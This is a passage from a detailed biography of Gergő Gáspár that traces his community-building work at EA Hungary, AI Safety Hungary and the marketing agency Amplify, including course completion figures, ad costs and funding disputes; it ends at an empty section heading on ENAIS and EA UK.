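# Gergő Gáspár: a professional biography, from EA Hungary through ENAIS to EA UK

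## Education and the path to effective altruism and AI safety

Gergő Gáspár is a Hungarian community organizer and the director of Effective Altruism UK (EA UK), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement in the UK. Since 2021 he has worked full-time to bring people into effective altruism and AI safety and help them find a place there, first among students in Budapest and later for groups in other countries. He also writes *Building Capacity*, a newsletter about this kind of work, and posts as "gergo" on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

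The list below follows the summary of his career that the board of EA UK gave when it announced his appointment. Some dates come from gergo's list of forum posts and from *Growing together*, a joint report by EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary on their work up to the end of 2024.

- 2019 or 2020 (the sources disagree): volunteer organizer of effective altruism meetups in Hungary
- Around 2020 to 2021: volunteer charity analyst, then analysis coordinator, at SoGive, a British charity-research group
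- September 2021: paid organizer of the student group that grew into EA Hungary; still its director in autumn 2023, and by the end of 2024 a part-time strategic advisor
- 2022: founder of the Budapest group that became AI Safety Hungary
- About 2024 to 2025: part-time director of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), which advertised for an executive director in October 2025
- Autumn 2024: co-founder of Amplify, a marketing agency for organizations in both fields
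- February 2026: director of EA UK

Most of this record comes from Gáspár's own forum profiles, blog posts and reports on groups he ran. Even EA UK's announcement follows his profile closely. The few descriptions by other people are all friendly. Brain Bar, a festival about the future, billed him as the founder of Budapest AI Safety on the page advertising his talk. Attila Ujvari, who runs the residential centre CEEALAR (also known as the EA Hotel), congratulated him on the EA UK job and recalled that his own foundation had worked with Gáspár when he led EA Hungary. These sources are good enough evidence that he held the posts, but only he and his colleagues have described the reasons for his choices and most of the results.

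### What the work consists of

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to choose the careers, donations and causes that do the most good. Grace Adams, who heads the movement's Australian organization, has built her career around how to do the most good with the resources at hand, according to Probono Australia's *Changing the Way We Think About Giving* (2026). Some followers compare charities by what each achieves for a given sum, some pledge a tenth of their income, and others choose a profession for its effect on the world.

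AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It is separate from effective altruism, but many people in effective altruism count advanced AI among the gravest risks humanity faces and move into AI safety. The overlap is large in Hungary, where EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary share staff and several people took both groups' courses.

Fieldbuilding means bringing people into a field and supporting them once they are there, through courses, events, career advice and new organizations. Organizers usually call this "community building" when they do it for a local group. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours argues in *Building the field of AI safety* that an hour of good fieldbuilding can lead to many hours of research or policy work by other people. It adds that the work is badly neglected because many people who could do it well prefer to do the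 research themselves.

The multiplier holds only if the recruits would not have joined anyway. Organizers therefore try to count "counterfactual" results, those that would not have happened without their work. For most conferences, for example, EA Hungary's reports give both the number of members who attended and how many of them probably would not have gone if the group had not existed. The second figure is always the organizer's estimate, since it cannot be observed.

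Local groups do fairly standard work from week to week, which Gáspár described in *The Three Pillars* (2026), a guide for new organizers. A group first recruits new people, mostly by advertising an introductory course (often called a fellowship) of weekly readings and small-group discussions, usually eight sessions long. The discussion leaders then tell the organizer which participants seem able and keen. The organizer calls those people one by one, advises them on next steps and pushes them to apply for suitable openings. The rest of the work is introducing members to one another through meetups, paper discussions, a newsletter and the movement's conferences, called EAG if international and EAGx if regional. The Budapest AI Safety Group similarly described itself as a provider of courses, events, hackathons and free one-to-one mentoring.

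As a rough rule of thumb, Gáspár estimates that 1–5% of people who take an introductory course will eventually move into EA or AI safety work, depending on how selective the group is. He concedes that nobody has solid data on how to select participants well. If his estimate is roughly right, a course that loses nearly everyone may still have succeeded, so he tells organizers not to feel bad about low retention. He says he once wrongly assumed that members who had won a place in a selective program, or a job, no longer needed him. He later found that they often get stuck afterwards, and now checks in with older members every four to six months.

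### Education

Gáspár says in both *Introducing the Field Building Blog* and an older version of his forum profile that his academic background is in psychology and that he has done some academic research in the subject. He names no topic or publication.

Gáspár has described only one of his degrees in any detail, a second master's, in philosophy, which he began at Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) in Budapest in autumn 2021. *Community Building from scratch* (2023), his report with EA Hungary on the group's first year, mentions it. "Second" implies that he already held a master's, quite possibly in psychology, but his forum profiles, his blog's introduction and EA UK's announcement do not list his earlier degrees or where he took them. They do not mention the philosophy degree either, so it is unclear whether he finished it. The half-time paid job as an organizer that he took on that same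 autumn would have given him a reason not to, since it became full-time, in his words, "pretty quickly".

Enrolling at ELTE gave him a place to start the group he founded that autumn. It began as a student club, and he recruited its first course participants from the Facebook groups of the university's degree programs.

### How he came to effective altruism

Gáspár found effective altruism through Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who argues that people in rich countries should give far more to relieve extreme poverty. This was "sometime in 2020", according to the first-year report. On June 13 and 14 of that year, he attended EAGxVirtual, an online conference, and met a few other people from Hungary. Six people came to their first in-person meetup in August. Because of the pandemic, the group then moved back online and met about once a month.

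The members also took the movement's courses before offering them to others. Seven took the introductory course, and four went on to the in-depth course. Gáspár now recommends a similar approach. In *The Three Pillars*, he advises anyone starting a group to look first for people nearby who already know the ideas, and suggests asking the conference organizers for the names of past attendees from the same country who have agreed to share them.

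Catherine Low of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which advises and funds local groups, helped him. They spoke about every six weeks during this period and afterward, and he credits her with teaching him a great deal. The first-year report and the report on 2024 both list her in their acknowledgments. Under the later report, a commenter from CEA replied that, looking back, few conversations with organizers had perhaps been as useful as those first ones with the Hungarian group. The commenter was presumably Low, since the reply returned the thanks. It is one of the few places where someone else supports part of his account, though she was not a neutral source because she had advised him.

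Over the same months he volunteered for SoGive, which has worked since 2017 to help donors base their giving on evidence. For several years SoGive estimated the cost-effectiveness of a growing list of British charities, and it originally set up its volunteer program to get help with that analysis. Gáspár started as an analyst and then became analysis coordinator, a role in which he taught newcomers the basics of charity analysis and handled routine administration. He thinks the experience sped up his involvement in the movement and later made him a better organizer, because he had already run things and mentored people when he came to EA Hungary.

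In 2021 he applied for a half-time salary from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants for this kind of work. He believes that the meetups, the courses and the SoGive work together gave him a strong enough track record to get the funding. In a footnote he wrote that he did not know how much of a record funders want, and that he doubted volunteering for an EA organization was necessary, though he assumed they would look for some experience of community building.

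SoGive also connects him to his current employer, EA UK. Sanjay Joshi, who oversees SoGive, helped found EA UK and was one of its first trustees, according to CEEALAR's *Our team* page. The Charity Commission's *Effective Altruism UK* entry dates the charity's registration to December 2016, so Gáspár was volunteering for one of its founders years before he came to run it. EA UK's board listed SoGive among his earlier experience without mentioning this connection.

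In his current forum profile, Gáspár writes that his "journey into communitybuilding started in 2019" with volunteer EA meetups. The same sentence appears in his older profile and in the blog introduction, and EA UK's board also says he has held community building roles since 2019. But he cannot have organized EA meetups in 2019 if he first heard of EA in 2020. The 2020 version looks more reliable. He wrote it down by January 2023, much closer to the events, and tied it to a conference with known dates and to a meetup for which he gave the month and headcount. The 2019 version is a single line he has repeated across biographies, and EA UK most likely took the year from him. He may have misremembered, or he may have been counting something earlier that he never described.

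At least one other line in the profile seems to be out of date. The version that introduces him as director of EA UK still describes him as leading the Hungarian AI safety group, in wording unchanged from when he was director of ENAIS.

### The turn to AI safety

Gáspár discovered AI safety through effective altruism. He had come to the movement because of global poverty, and for a long time AI was not among his main worries. As he read more about AI safety and about reducing existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future), he came to think the problem was important, but he still could not see what someone with his training could do about it. Many people who accept the arguments for a cause get stuck at this point, and much of his work since then has been aimed at them.

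He attributed this change to a retreat for community builders in summer 2022, after the EAG conference in San Francisco. He talked there with other organizers about how people like them could contribute, and came away convinced that he could do so without a degree in science or engineering. He later read *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine much more intelligent than humans could be extremely hard to control. He wrote that the book gave him a big push to learn more and to contribute. He described the shift as gradual and still going on when he wrote about it after his AI safety group's first months.

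In December 2025 Gáspár published a post titled "Against (most) community retreats", and in comments from around that time he argued that retreats cost more per new connection than larger events do. He was criticizing subsidized two- or three-day retreats for a local group's members, whereas the 2022 retreat brought organizers together. Still, counting connections per dollar would miss results like his own change of direction.

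He first studied AI safety in a structured way that autumn, when he led a technical introductory course on it for about ten people while taking the course himself for the first time. He acknowledged that this was odd, as some of the participants knew more than he did. He would not have felt able to teach students who were new to AI safety, but he already knew these participants and saw his role as bringing them together and starting the conversation.

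The doubt persisted for some time, and he later wrote that he had suffered "a lot of impostor syndrome" about wanting to start an AI safety group without a scientific or technical background. Looking back, he judged the feeling mostly unjustified and was glad it had not stopped him, although he granted that such a background would have made some things easier. One reason he gave was that policy work, which does not require the same training, had become more prominent in the field over the previous year. The other was that he had been able to hire people part-time to lead the technical and policy courses, which left him free for operations and strategy.

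The second reason matters more. Gáspár could do without technical knowledge because he could pay people who had it, and he could pay them because funders already knew him as an organizer. Someone with the same psychology degree but no grant would have had to teach the technical course alone. Gáspár did so in autumn 2022, but he did not think he could have done it for beginners.

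## Founding and running EA Hungary

Gáspár began paid half-time work on the group in mid-September 2021, funded by the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF). Among the fund's grants from that autumn, *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) lists $2,400 to Baksa Gergely Gáspár, a fuller form of his name, "for EA Budapest and EA ELTE". Only three of the other local-group grants listed were smaller, and the fund paid $34,213 for a year of one organizer's work in Estonia. The entry has no description, so the money may have covered a few months of half-time pay, the group's expenses or some of both. The fund accepted 78.5% of applications that autumn, which its managers attributed mainly to the many university groups applying.

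The grant entry names two groups, which fits Gáspár's account that the project quickly outgrew its university. The ELTE club soon became a group for students across Budapest and "eventually", in the words of his older forum profile, a national group called EA Hungary. Expanding beyond Budapest took much longer. Two years in, the group had members in three cities, but about 95% of them lived in Budapest. Its first official event outside the capital was a meetup of about 13 people in the southern city of Pécs in autumn 2022, and he later regretted not following it up properly.

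### How the group recruited

Recruitment started on Facebook, which Gáspár described as still the most widely used social network in Hungary. He advertised the first introductory course almost entirely there. Twenty-six people applied and 22 finished. He filled the spring 2022 course the same way. That summer he added paid Facebook and Instagram ads and called the results promising. A table at a student conference brought in only about 20 email addresses.

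Weekly socials during the spring course drew five to ten people, and the course ended with a meal. After each introductory course, Gáspár tried to have a one-to-one call with everyone who had finished. He meant to call people again after the follow-on in-depth course, but often ran out of time.

Fewer people went on to the in-depth course. Thirteen finished it in spring 2022, but only seven applied in the summer and five finished. This discouraged Gáspár, since the group had plenty of excited members. He guessed that students were too busy in summer for an eight-week course. Around ten people offered to volunteer after the spring introductory course, but he found that a few of the keenest did most of the work.

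The last step was a conference trip, with EA Hungary's members travelling together and staying in the same hotel so that shy people would not think they had to go alone. Fourteen went to EAGxPrague in spring 2022 and 33 to EAGxBerlin that September. In August 2022, the group also held a three-day retreat for 20 student members, which it advertised as a "community conference" because that sounded less weird. Gáspár thought the retreat was very valuable, mainly for the friendships people made there, but only seven of the 20 filled in the feedback form.

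### The split course

In August 2022 EA Hungary tried splitting the introductory course into two halves. It advertised only the first four sessions, ran them from Monday to Thursday of one week with a social on the Friday, and then invited participants to four more. Twenty-three people finished the first half. Thirteen signed up for the second, and all of them finished it.

Gáspár took the idea of splitting the course partly from a forum post arguing that a four-week course works better than an eight-week one. Someone who has never heard of effective altruism has little reason to commit to eight weeks of a subject and a group of strangers they may not like, and four sessions are easier to agree to. The course was split rather than just shortened so that keen participants could continue to the end instead of everyone learning less.

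There is little evidence that splitting the course attracts more people. Gáspár's best guess is that it raises applications by 10–20%, though he admits this would be hard to measure. The August pilot cannot settle the question, because the group also began paying for ads that summer and had only just finished another round. In that earlier, unsplit round, 17 people completed all eight sessions. In the August pilot, 13 did, and another ten completed half the course.

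At first he thought these ten had stopped for lack of time, and he hoped they would finish later. After more rounds, he conceded that most people who stop halfway do not come back, even if they seemed excited. They expect to be less busy next semester but end up busier. He now advises organizers to follow up personally with the most promising ones. By his count, 82 people had finished the first half of a split course, and 51 of them (about 62%) had finished the second. The rate ranged from 30% in one intensive round to 83% in a weekly one. None of EA Hungary's own rounds had a rate that low, so the count presumably includes AI safety courses.

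Splitting the courses also made them harder to run. Some discussion leaders did not know the format had changed and confused participants by referring to sessions those participants had not signed up for. Others mentioned the second half too late for people to plan for it. When organizers called the second half optional, participants could take that to mean they could skip any session. People also told Gáspár that the intensive week had left them exhausted.

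Gáspár thought that whether the trade was worth making depended on where a group's value comes from. If it comes mostly from a few members who end up very committed, a group should make its course as easy to enter as it can and then support those few well. But he wrote that he really did not know whether such people would have signed up for eight weeks anyway. He was impressed by two students who did only the first half of an AI safety course, got into a conference in Poland and went on to start an effective altruism group at their own university, though he warned that this experience might have influenced him too much.

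In *You can run more than one fellowship per semester if you want to* (2023), Gáspár suggested running a weekly course alongside an intensive one during the autumn break, then merging the two groups of participants for the second half. This is the hardest version to run because the weekly groups have to reach the halfway point on time. In a May 2024 update to the post, he wrote that a spring-break version had gone relatively well.

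### Results of the first two years

The table gives Gáspár's figures for each round of the introductory course from autumn 2021 to summer 2023. A dash marks a number he did not record or that does not apply.

| Round | Applied | Finished first four sessions | Finished all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | 26 | – | 22 |
| Spring 2022 | – | – | 19 |
| June–July 2022 | 24 | – | 17 |
| Summer 2022, for professionals | – | – | 5 |
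| August 2022, split | – | 23 | 13 |
| Autumn 2022, split | 21 | 12 | 10 |
| Autumn 2022, with a student residence | – | – | 4 |
| Early 2023, split | about 33 | 24 | 17 |
| Spring 2023, split | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Summer 2023, split | – | 8 | 5 |

For the first year, Gáspár and EA Hungary reported more than 100 applicants to the introductory course, 88 of whom completed it. The figure of 88 is too high if completing means attending all eight sessions, since the first five rows add up to 76. He probably also counted the ten people who stopped halfway in August, which brings the total to 86 and leaves two unexplained.

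His remaining totals are more consistent with his breakdowns. He reported about 110 one-to-one calls, and his figures for the separate periods add up to about 100, though one of them is a rough estimate because he had not kept count. He also estimated that about 35 people went to EAGx conferences who would not have gone without EA Hungary, 11 to Prague and 24 to Berlin. The Berlin conference fell right at the end of the year, and he was unsure which year to count it in, but he included it because the group had done most of the preparation over the summer.

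Two members had pledged to give away 10% of their income. Most of the others were students still learning about effective altruism, so Gáspár described the group's impact so far as "instrumental", meaning it would count only if those students later did something useful.

In the second year, 41 people finished the whole introductory course, down from 76 in the first. In the best round, an intensive one held before the spring 2023 semester, 29 people started and 17 finished both halves. The weekly course that followed drew 11 applicants. Gáspár suspected that the intensive round had already taken most of the interested students, but he was not sure. The group also had little time for marketing, and its social media ads barely ran because Meta did not spend the budget. Marketing went badly again in the summer, which he attributed to "internal troubles".

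Conference attendance, by contrast, rose. Gáspár estimates that the group brought about 18 people to Rotterdam, 24 to Warsaw and 9 to Berlin who would not otherwise have gone, a total of about 51, compared with 35 the year before. Some of those in Warsaw, however, came through the new AI safety group that had separated from EA Hungary that spring. Twelve people finished the in-depth course in spring 2023. He cannot say how many of the 15 who took it the previous autumn finished, because he kept no exact record and only two returned the feedback form.

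In November 2022 Gáspár gave an introductory talk on effective altruism to about 40 people, mostly engineers, at a technology company where a member of the group had contacts. It went well, and four of them joined a reading group. EA Hungary then tried to arrange for Giving What We Can, the organization behind the 10% pledge, to give an online talk to all of the company's roughly 6,000 employees. The company backed out over concerns about effective altruism's reputation. Gáspár did not say what the concerns were, but FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, had collapsed in the same month as his talk. He still hoped that volunteers inside the company might organize the event without its HR department.

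### What he thought he had done wrong

Gáspár counted trying to grow the organization too quickly among his biggest mistakes of the second year. After taking on a half-time colleague in July 2022, he wanted to hire more people. He later called this "quite naive", even though money for community building was much easier to get at the time. Barnes and Zhang (2023) reported in *June 2023* that the EAIF had recommended funding for 51% of the applications it evaluated in 2022 and 43% of those it had decided on by early June 2023, and that the fund was now seriously short of money. It kept supporting EA Hungary, paying in 2023 for two internships and for six months of staff salaries shared with the AI safety group.

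He was also unprepared to manage the people he hired. He wrote, with some embarrassment, that he had not thought of management as a skill one has to learn. Predictable problems followed, such as poor communication and unclear expectations. He wished he had asked CEA for help sooner, but he had assumed it had bigger problems during the FTX crisis. Later he found it useful to schedule regular check-ins, set aside time to discuss how the team was working together, and write down who was responsible for what.

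Gáspár counted about 105 calls in autumn 2022. About half were on managing staff, and only about 30% were mentoring calls with members. That makes roughly 30 mentoring calls, about as many as he had made in the spring, before he hired anyone. He considered these calls extremely valuable and easy to neglect, and resolved to make more of them. At the end of 2024, when he was no longer director, EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary acknowledged that they had still not consistently given promising members career support.

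Gáspár also thought he had been too slow to deal with problems between people in the community, which over the second year ranged "from mundane to pretty serious ones". He said that CEA's community health team, which advises groups on such matters, had always helped when he needed it. When a problem was minor, he tended to put off talking to the person unless it happened again. He put this down to being agreeable, and hoped to act a little sooner in future without policing everyone.

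Gáspár chose not to publish members' career outcomes. He kept track of how the group had supported people and how much difference he thought it had made, but he considered this information sensitive and full of guesswork, and did not want to share it even without names. His concern is reasonable, especially in a community small enough for members to recognize one another. However, outsiders can see only counts of courses, calls and conference trips, and cannot check whether these led to the careers the group was set up to encourage.

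### Handing over to Milán Alexy

In autumn 2023 EA Hungary had two paid staff, Gáspár as director and Milán Alexy as operations lead, who together worked 35 hours a week. The group was still trying to establish itself outside its original circle of students. It supported two students at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics who ran an introductory course for eight people, but their group then went dormant. A similar attempt at the University of Pécs lasted no more than a semester because the organizers moved away. From spring 2024 EA Hungary held all its courses online, partly to save money and also to let people elsewhere in the country join. Most new members still came from Budapest.

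Alexy replaced Gáspár as director in autumn 2024, and Gáspár stayed on as a strategic advisor with fewer hours. The two groups noted the change in their joint report but gave no reason for it, though Gáspár and his colleagues launched Amplify that same autumn. By the end of the year EA Hungary had a team of four, who together worked about 45 hours a week. The EAIF paid their salaries, and CEA covered the group's other costs.

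## AI Safety Hungary and the marketing agency Amplify

The AI safety group began with EA Hungary members who were already interested in the subject. About ten of them took the pilot course Gáspár led in autumn 2022. At the end of January 2023 he hosted a hackathon with Alignment Jam, which organizes these short events where teams work on a research problem. Twelve people joined and seven stayed to the end. Gáspár had never been to a hackathon and decided at the last minute to host this one, partly for the practice and partly to meet people who might take the next course.

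### Budapest AI Safety

Gáspár launched the group as Budapest AI Safety in February 2023. Its main course was AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum from the training organization BlueDot Impact, with a technical track and a policy track. The group followed the example of student groups at Harvard and MIT and had participants read the texts during the sessions, so they had nothing to prepare.

The first round was an intensive week just before the spring semester, in the split format EA Hungary was already using. Twenty-two people applied, about half for each track. Participants liked it, but the discussion leaders found it stressful because they had little experience and had to prepare a new session every day. Gáspár postponed the second half because of what he called "internal troubles", expecting people to join the weekly course when it reached week five. Most never did, although the keener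 ones stayed in touch with the group. The weekly course had 13 applicants, of whom ten started and seven finished. The next split round went better, with 21 applicants, 19 starters and about ten finishing both halves.

At the end of February the group held a retreat for about 20 people. Gáspár had left inviting mentors until very late, and he assumed that an AI safety retreat needed at least one person with research experience. Someone from Apart Research was willing to fly in. But most attendees were beginners, and three local members who had been studying the subject for six to twelve months answered their questions well. Gáspár was glad that nobody had made the trip.

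A second hackathon, on AI governance, had about 45 sign-ups and 18 participants, 14 of whom took part seriously. Gáspár later hired someone who had first learned about AI safety there. He also met someone who put him in touch with a youth organization, which led to a small slot at Brain Bar, where he spoke about building communities that respond to AI.

Gáspár was as reluctant to publish career outcomes here as at EA Hungary, but he mentioned a few. One member had won a place in SERI MATS, a selective research training program; another had joined AI Safety Camp; and a couple had significantly changed their career plans. He found the AI safety course somewhat easier to advertise than the effective altruism one. It attracted more academically inclined people, many of whom he thought would not have applied to the other course.

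### Running it without technical training

Gáspár made up for his lack of technical training by hiring. In autumn 2023 the group had four part-time staff, who together worked 70 hours a week: Gáspár as director, Milán Alexy running operations, and a lead for each track, whom EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary name only as Melinda (technical) and Kambar (policy). A policy lead who started that autumn worked about 12 hours a week (0.3 FTE), and a new technical lead who started in early 2024 worked about ten. Volunteers, usually people who had done well on an earlier course, led most of the discussions.

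The technical post was hard to keep filled. In December 2024 AI Safety Hungary advertised it again in *AIS Hungary is hiring a part time Technical Lead*, apparently looking for at least its third technical lead since autumn 2023. The new lead would work closely with Gáspár, teach the introductory course, supervise student research projects and write the technical part of the newsletter. Ideally, the lead would also have done alignment research and be able to give career advice. The pay was $10–14 an hour before tax, with up to $10 more for an exceptional candidate. Someone with research experience could probably earn more elsewhere.

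EA Funds, the EAIF's parent organization, paid the salaries, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy covered other costs. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hungary AI Safety Capacity Building* lists a grant of $22,450 for seminars, career guidance and support for courses run by local groups.

Looking back on the first six months, Gáspár thought he had pushed the team too hard. He described himself as a perfectionist, and he had wanted the group to grow quickly because he was worried about AI and how little time might be left. He wrote that this led to "overly ambitious goals that will strain yourself and your team", which he thought had probably reduced what the group could achieve in the long run. During the same months, he was also learning to manage staff at EA Hungary, where he worked with many of the same people.

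### The courses in 2024

In early 2024 the group opened its courses to the whole country and renamed itself AI Safety Hungary. Like EA Hungary, it moved its courses online, and it found that completion rates had been fairly similar in person and online. It also shortened the application form and bought more ads. By the end of the year it had five part-time staff working about 86 hours a week in total, or roughly 2.2 full-time equivalents. In his forum profile, Gáspár counts it among the few AI safety groups with more than two full-time equivalents.

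The table shows both groups' introductory courses over this period. A dash means that they had no data.

| Course and round | Applied | Started | Finished first four sessions | Finished course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, autumn 2023 | 38 | 26 | 18 | 16 |
| AI safety, spring 2024 | 72 | 32 | 30 | 17 |
| AI safety, summer 2024 | 132 | – | 36 | 22 |
| AI safety, autumn 2024 | 136 | 30 | 29 | 14 |
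| EA, autumn 2023 | 19 | – | 15 | 5 |
| EA, spring 2024 | 67 | – | 23 | 13 |
| EA, summer 2024 | 47 | – | 12 | 4 |
| EA, autumn 2024 | 101 | 30 | 18 | 11 |

Between autumn 2023 and autumn 2024, applications to the AI safety course rose from 38 to 136, but completions fell from 16 to 14. The share of applicants who finished the course fell from 42% to 10%. The ads may have mostly attracted people who were only mildly curious.

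That may be true, but too much else changed in the same year to tell from these numbers. A shorter form makes it easier to apply on a whim, and an online course open to the whole country attracts a different set of people. In summer 2024 the group also began running its course with AI Safety Dublin, and later with AIS Global Society as well. The group had relied on ads from its first months, so the autumn 2023 round had them too. The table also does not separate applicants the organizers rejected from those who never showed up.

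More people finished the first half of the AI safety course in autumn 2024 than a year earlier, but fewer finished the whole course. Of the 30 people who started in 2024, 29 finished the first half, and about half of them then stopped. In 2023, 18 of 26 finished the first half, and nearly all of them continued. Completions of the EA course more than doubled over the same year, from 5 to 11.

The number of promising participants who came through the ads is a more direct measure, because it counts only people who turned up. Over the whole period, discussion leaders described 23 such participants in the AI safety courses and 22 in the EA courses as promising. These counts depend on the leaders' judgment, and some of these people might have found the courses anyway.

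The groups' other outreach had done poorly. Two guest lectures on AI safety at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics each brought fewer than ten newsletter sign-ups. Courses run with student residences added 11 participants in AI safety and three or four in effective altruism, and many of the effective altruism participants came mainly for credit. By autumn 2024 both groups had decided to put less effort into lectures, and expanding the ads seemed more promising.

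### From buying ads to running an agency

Gáspár published his first figures on the ads in August 2023, in *gergo's Quick takes*. Five campaigns for the two groups had cost $1,019 and brought in 34 applicants, at about $30 each. He considered about 15 of them promising, or about $68 per promising applicant. The cost per highly motivated applicant varied from $20 to $142 between campaigns, and he did not yet know why.

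He thought the ads would be worth the money even if only 5% of the promising applicants ended up in a high-impact job. Five percent of 15 applicants is 0.75 people, so he was willing to spend about $1,360 on ads for each such career, plus his own time. That seems a reasonable bet if the 5% is right, but it was too early for him to check.

He later put the total at about $1,260 over a year and a half, for 53 applicants and four friends they brought along. He guessed that 20–35% of the applicants never started a course and that about 30% took it very seriously. The ads targeted people aged about 18 to 26 in and around Budapest, using a list of interests that a Czech organizer had compiled by interviewing members there. The ads worked particularly well with foreign students on scholarships, who were often isolated in Hungary and whom the groups had no other good way to reach.

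He warned that what worked in Hungary might not work elsewhere, and it did not work in Turkey. *Cost-Effectiveness Of Outreach Channels That Brought 100+ Applicants to EA Turkey Fellowships* (guneyulasturker, 2025) reported that about 70% of applications there came through personal referrals, debating circles and influencers, and that ads on Facebook and Instagram had almost no effect.

In 2024 Gáspár and Alexy began setting up ads for groups in other countries. The movement already had two marketing organizations, Good Impressions and User-Friendly, but neither worked with local groups. That autumn the two men launched Amplify to do so, reusing a system for analyzing ads that an EA Hungary intern had helped to build. In its first job advert, for a marketer working 15–30 hours a week, Amplify credited a grant from the EAIF with turning "a passion project into an established organisation".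 Paul Dodd, who had more than 15 years' experience in marketing but was new to effective altruism, joined as senior marketer and later became co-director.

Amplify tried to make the process easy for volunteers with little time. An organizer filled in a five-minute form about the course or event. Amplify sent back suggestions and a second form for approving the ads, then set up the ads. Amplify and the organizer reviewed the campaign on a call of about 30 minutes and launched it together at the end. After the course or event, Amplify asked how it had gone.

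Amplify's services were free at first. By late 2025 it normally asked groups to pay about half its costs and to spend another $500–1,000 on ads. Clients who could afford the full price paid $50 an hour. Amplify has also sought volunteers for work ranging from writing to data analysis, and a recent call for volunteers drew more than 160 responses.

### What Amplify achieved

Most of what is known about Amplify's results comes from *Runway till January*, a November 2025 funding appeal by gergo, Dodd and Amplify. It reported that the agency had supported more than 40 organizations and generated over 3,000 expressions of interest in introductory courses.

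The number of organizations is hard to reconcile with earlier figures. In their report on 2024, EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary gave about 40 organizations by January 2025 in the summary but about 20 clients in the appendix. If 40 was right, Amplify added hardly any organizations in the next ten months, so 20 seems more likely, unless the larger figure includes groups that Gáspár and Alexy had helped before the launch.

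An expression of interest means that someone saw an ad, left a name and email address, and asked for more information, which is a weaker commitment than applying. gergo and colleagues estimated "very conservatively" that 10% of these people, or more than 300, would take a course. That estimate is plausible but not especially cautious, because only 22% of those who applied to AI Safety Hungary's autumn 2024 course started it, and many people who leave an email address never apply.

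They did not have enough data to give a typical cost per participant, so they cited an older Hungarian analysis that put it at $25–30. They said this analysis predated both Covid and the war. That cannot be right if it covered these groups' ads, because EA Hungary first paid for ads in summer 2022.

The most striking figure in the appeal was a cost of about $570 per 10% giving pledge. It comes from one campaign for EA Netherlands, which brought three people to an introductory course. Two of them signed the pledge, so the campaign must have cost about $1,140, of which about $1,000 was Amplify's standard estimate of its own costs per client. If only one had signed, the cost per pledge would have doubled. The calculation also leaves out what EA Netherlands spent running the course and assumes that neither person would have pledged without the ads.

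Amplify also picked this campaign from at least 37 as a highlight. It would be fairer to divide the cost of all the campaigns by all the pledges that followed, but Amplify had not collected such data consistently. Another highlight, a cost of $1,700 for a place on the selective MARS research fellowship in Cambridge, is based on one successful applicant.

The better evidence is that EA Netherlands, after seeing the results of its free first campaign, paid Amplify to promote the EAGxAmsterdam conference. James Herbert of EA Netherlands also reported that noticeably more professionals were attending its courses.

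The appeal also listed careers that began with the Hungarian groups' own early campaigns, each costing under $400. One person who attended an AI safety hackathon later received a career grant from Open Philanthropy and did contract work for two policy organizations. That person also introduced the group to an experienced professional, presumably Attila Ujvari, who went on to direct the EA Hotel. Two people recruited through ads joined AI Safety Hungary's paid staff, and two students founded a university group in Budapest, which has since gone dormant. Gáspár cares most about outcomes like these, but there are too few to show what a typical campaign achieves.

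### The dispute over funding

Amplify received its first grants from Open Philanthropy and the EAIF, but neither renewed its support. Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors, also turned it down. By November 2025, Amplify was operating on $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, less than it had asked for, and warned that without donations it would have to pause or close in January.

Only the EAIF had explained its refusal. Amplify published the explanation, its own replies, and the fund's offer to discuss the decision further.

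The EAIF was not convinced that groups would do better with Amplify than with an ordinary commercial agency. Amplify answered that such agencies charge $150–250 an hour and have to learn about the field from scratch. Adam Jones, who had worked at BlueDot Impact, supported this in the comments, writing that BlueDot had wasted a lot of time explaining things to outside agencies and that work went much faster with people who already understood AI safety. This was Amplify's best reply, but a fund paying the subsidy has to consider the full cost of a campaign, not just the price to the client.

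The fund also expected much of the demand to come from less valuable projects. Amplify largely conceded this, admitting that many of its clients did not meet the EAIF's standard and that it should have been more selective, since many were volunteer groups whose results were hard to judge. It planned to favor groups that already had funding. This would exclude more small groups, especially in poorer countries, which were among the least able to pay for marketing.

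Finally, the EAIF did not find the cost per attendee competitive. Amplify pointed to its highlights and to a survey in which leaders of the movement's organizations valued a typical junior hire joining the community at about $2 million and a senior one at over $7 million. If those values are even roughly right, a marketing agency needs very few such hires to pay for itself. But Amplify could not say how many of its 3,000 contacts were good enough to be hired, so the EAIF's objection was reasonable on the evidence it had.

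David Moss of the research organization Rethink Priorities thought the problem went beyond Amplify. In his experience, funders do not want to pay for services to small groups, most of which fall below their standard, and they expect large organizations to cover the expense themselves. Yet even large organizations willing to put dozens of staff hours into a project often cannot find $500–1,000 for it. Gáspár replied that a few small groups do meet the standard, including the two Hungarian ones, and that Amplify hoped to persuade others to budget for marketing in future.

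Amplify's public appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund drew two donations, of $500 and $20, together about half of what Amplify said it needed to support one client.

On December 30 gergo added an update to the appeal, calling its tone too pessimistic. Amplify had won larger contracts shortly after publishing the appeal and was no longer at risk of closing. However, it could not take on free or subsidized work for the time being and planned to build up reserves first. The funders had been right that some clients would pay, but those clients did not include the small groups Amplify had set out to help.

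Gáspár planned to leave at the end of 2025 to run EA UK. He was by then an unpaid co-director in charge of strategy and fundraising, and the team listed his departure as a risk because he brought in clients and knew the movement well. He intended to keep joining strategy calls and to speak to Dodd every week. Alexy, who now directed both Hungarian groups, would help as a volunteer when Amplify was busy.

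In his 2026 profile, gergo describes his role at Amplify in the past tense. He wrote about marketing again that February, in a post on why the group Christians for Impact invests in it, but none of his posts up to September 2026 is about how Amplify is doing. The December update seems to be the latest public account of Amplify's finances. The only later trace is his withdrawal of the $520 from his Manifund account in spring 2026.

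## Leading ENAIS and moving to EA UK

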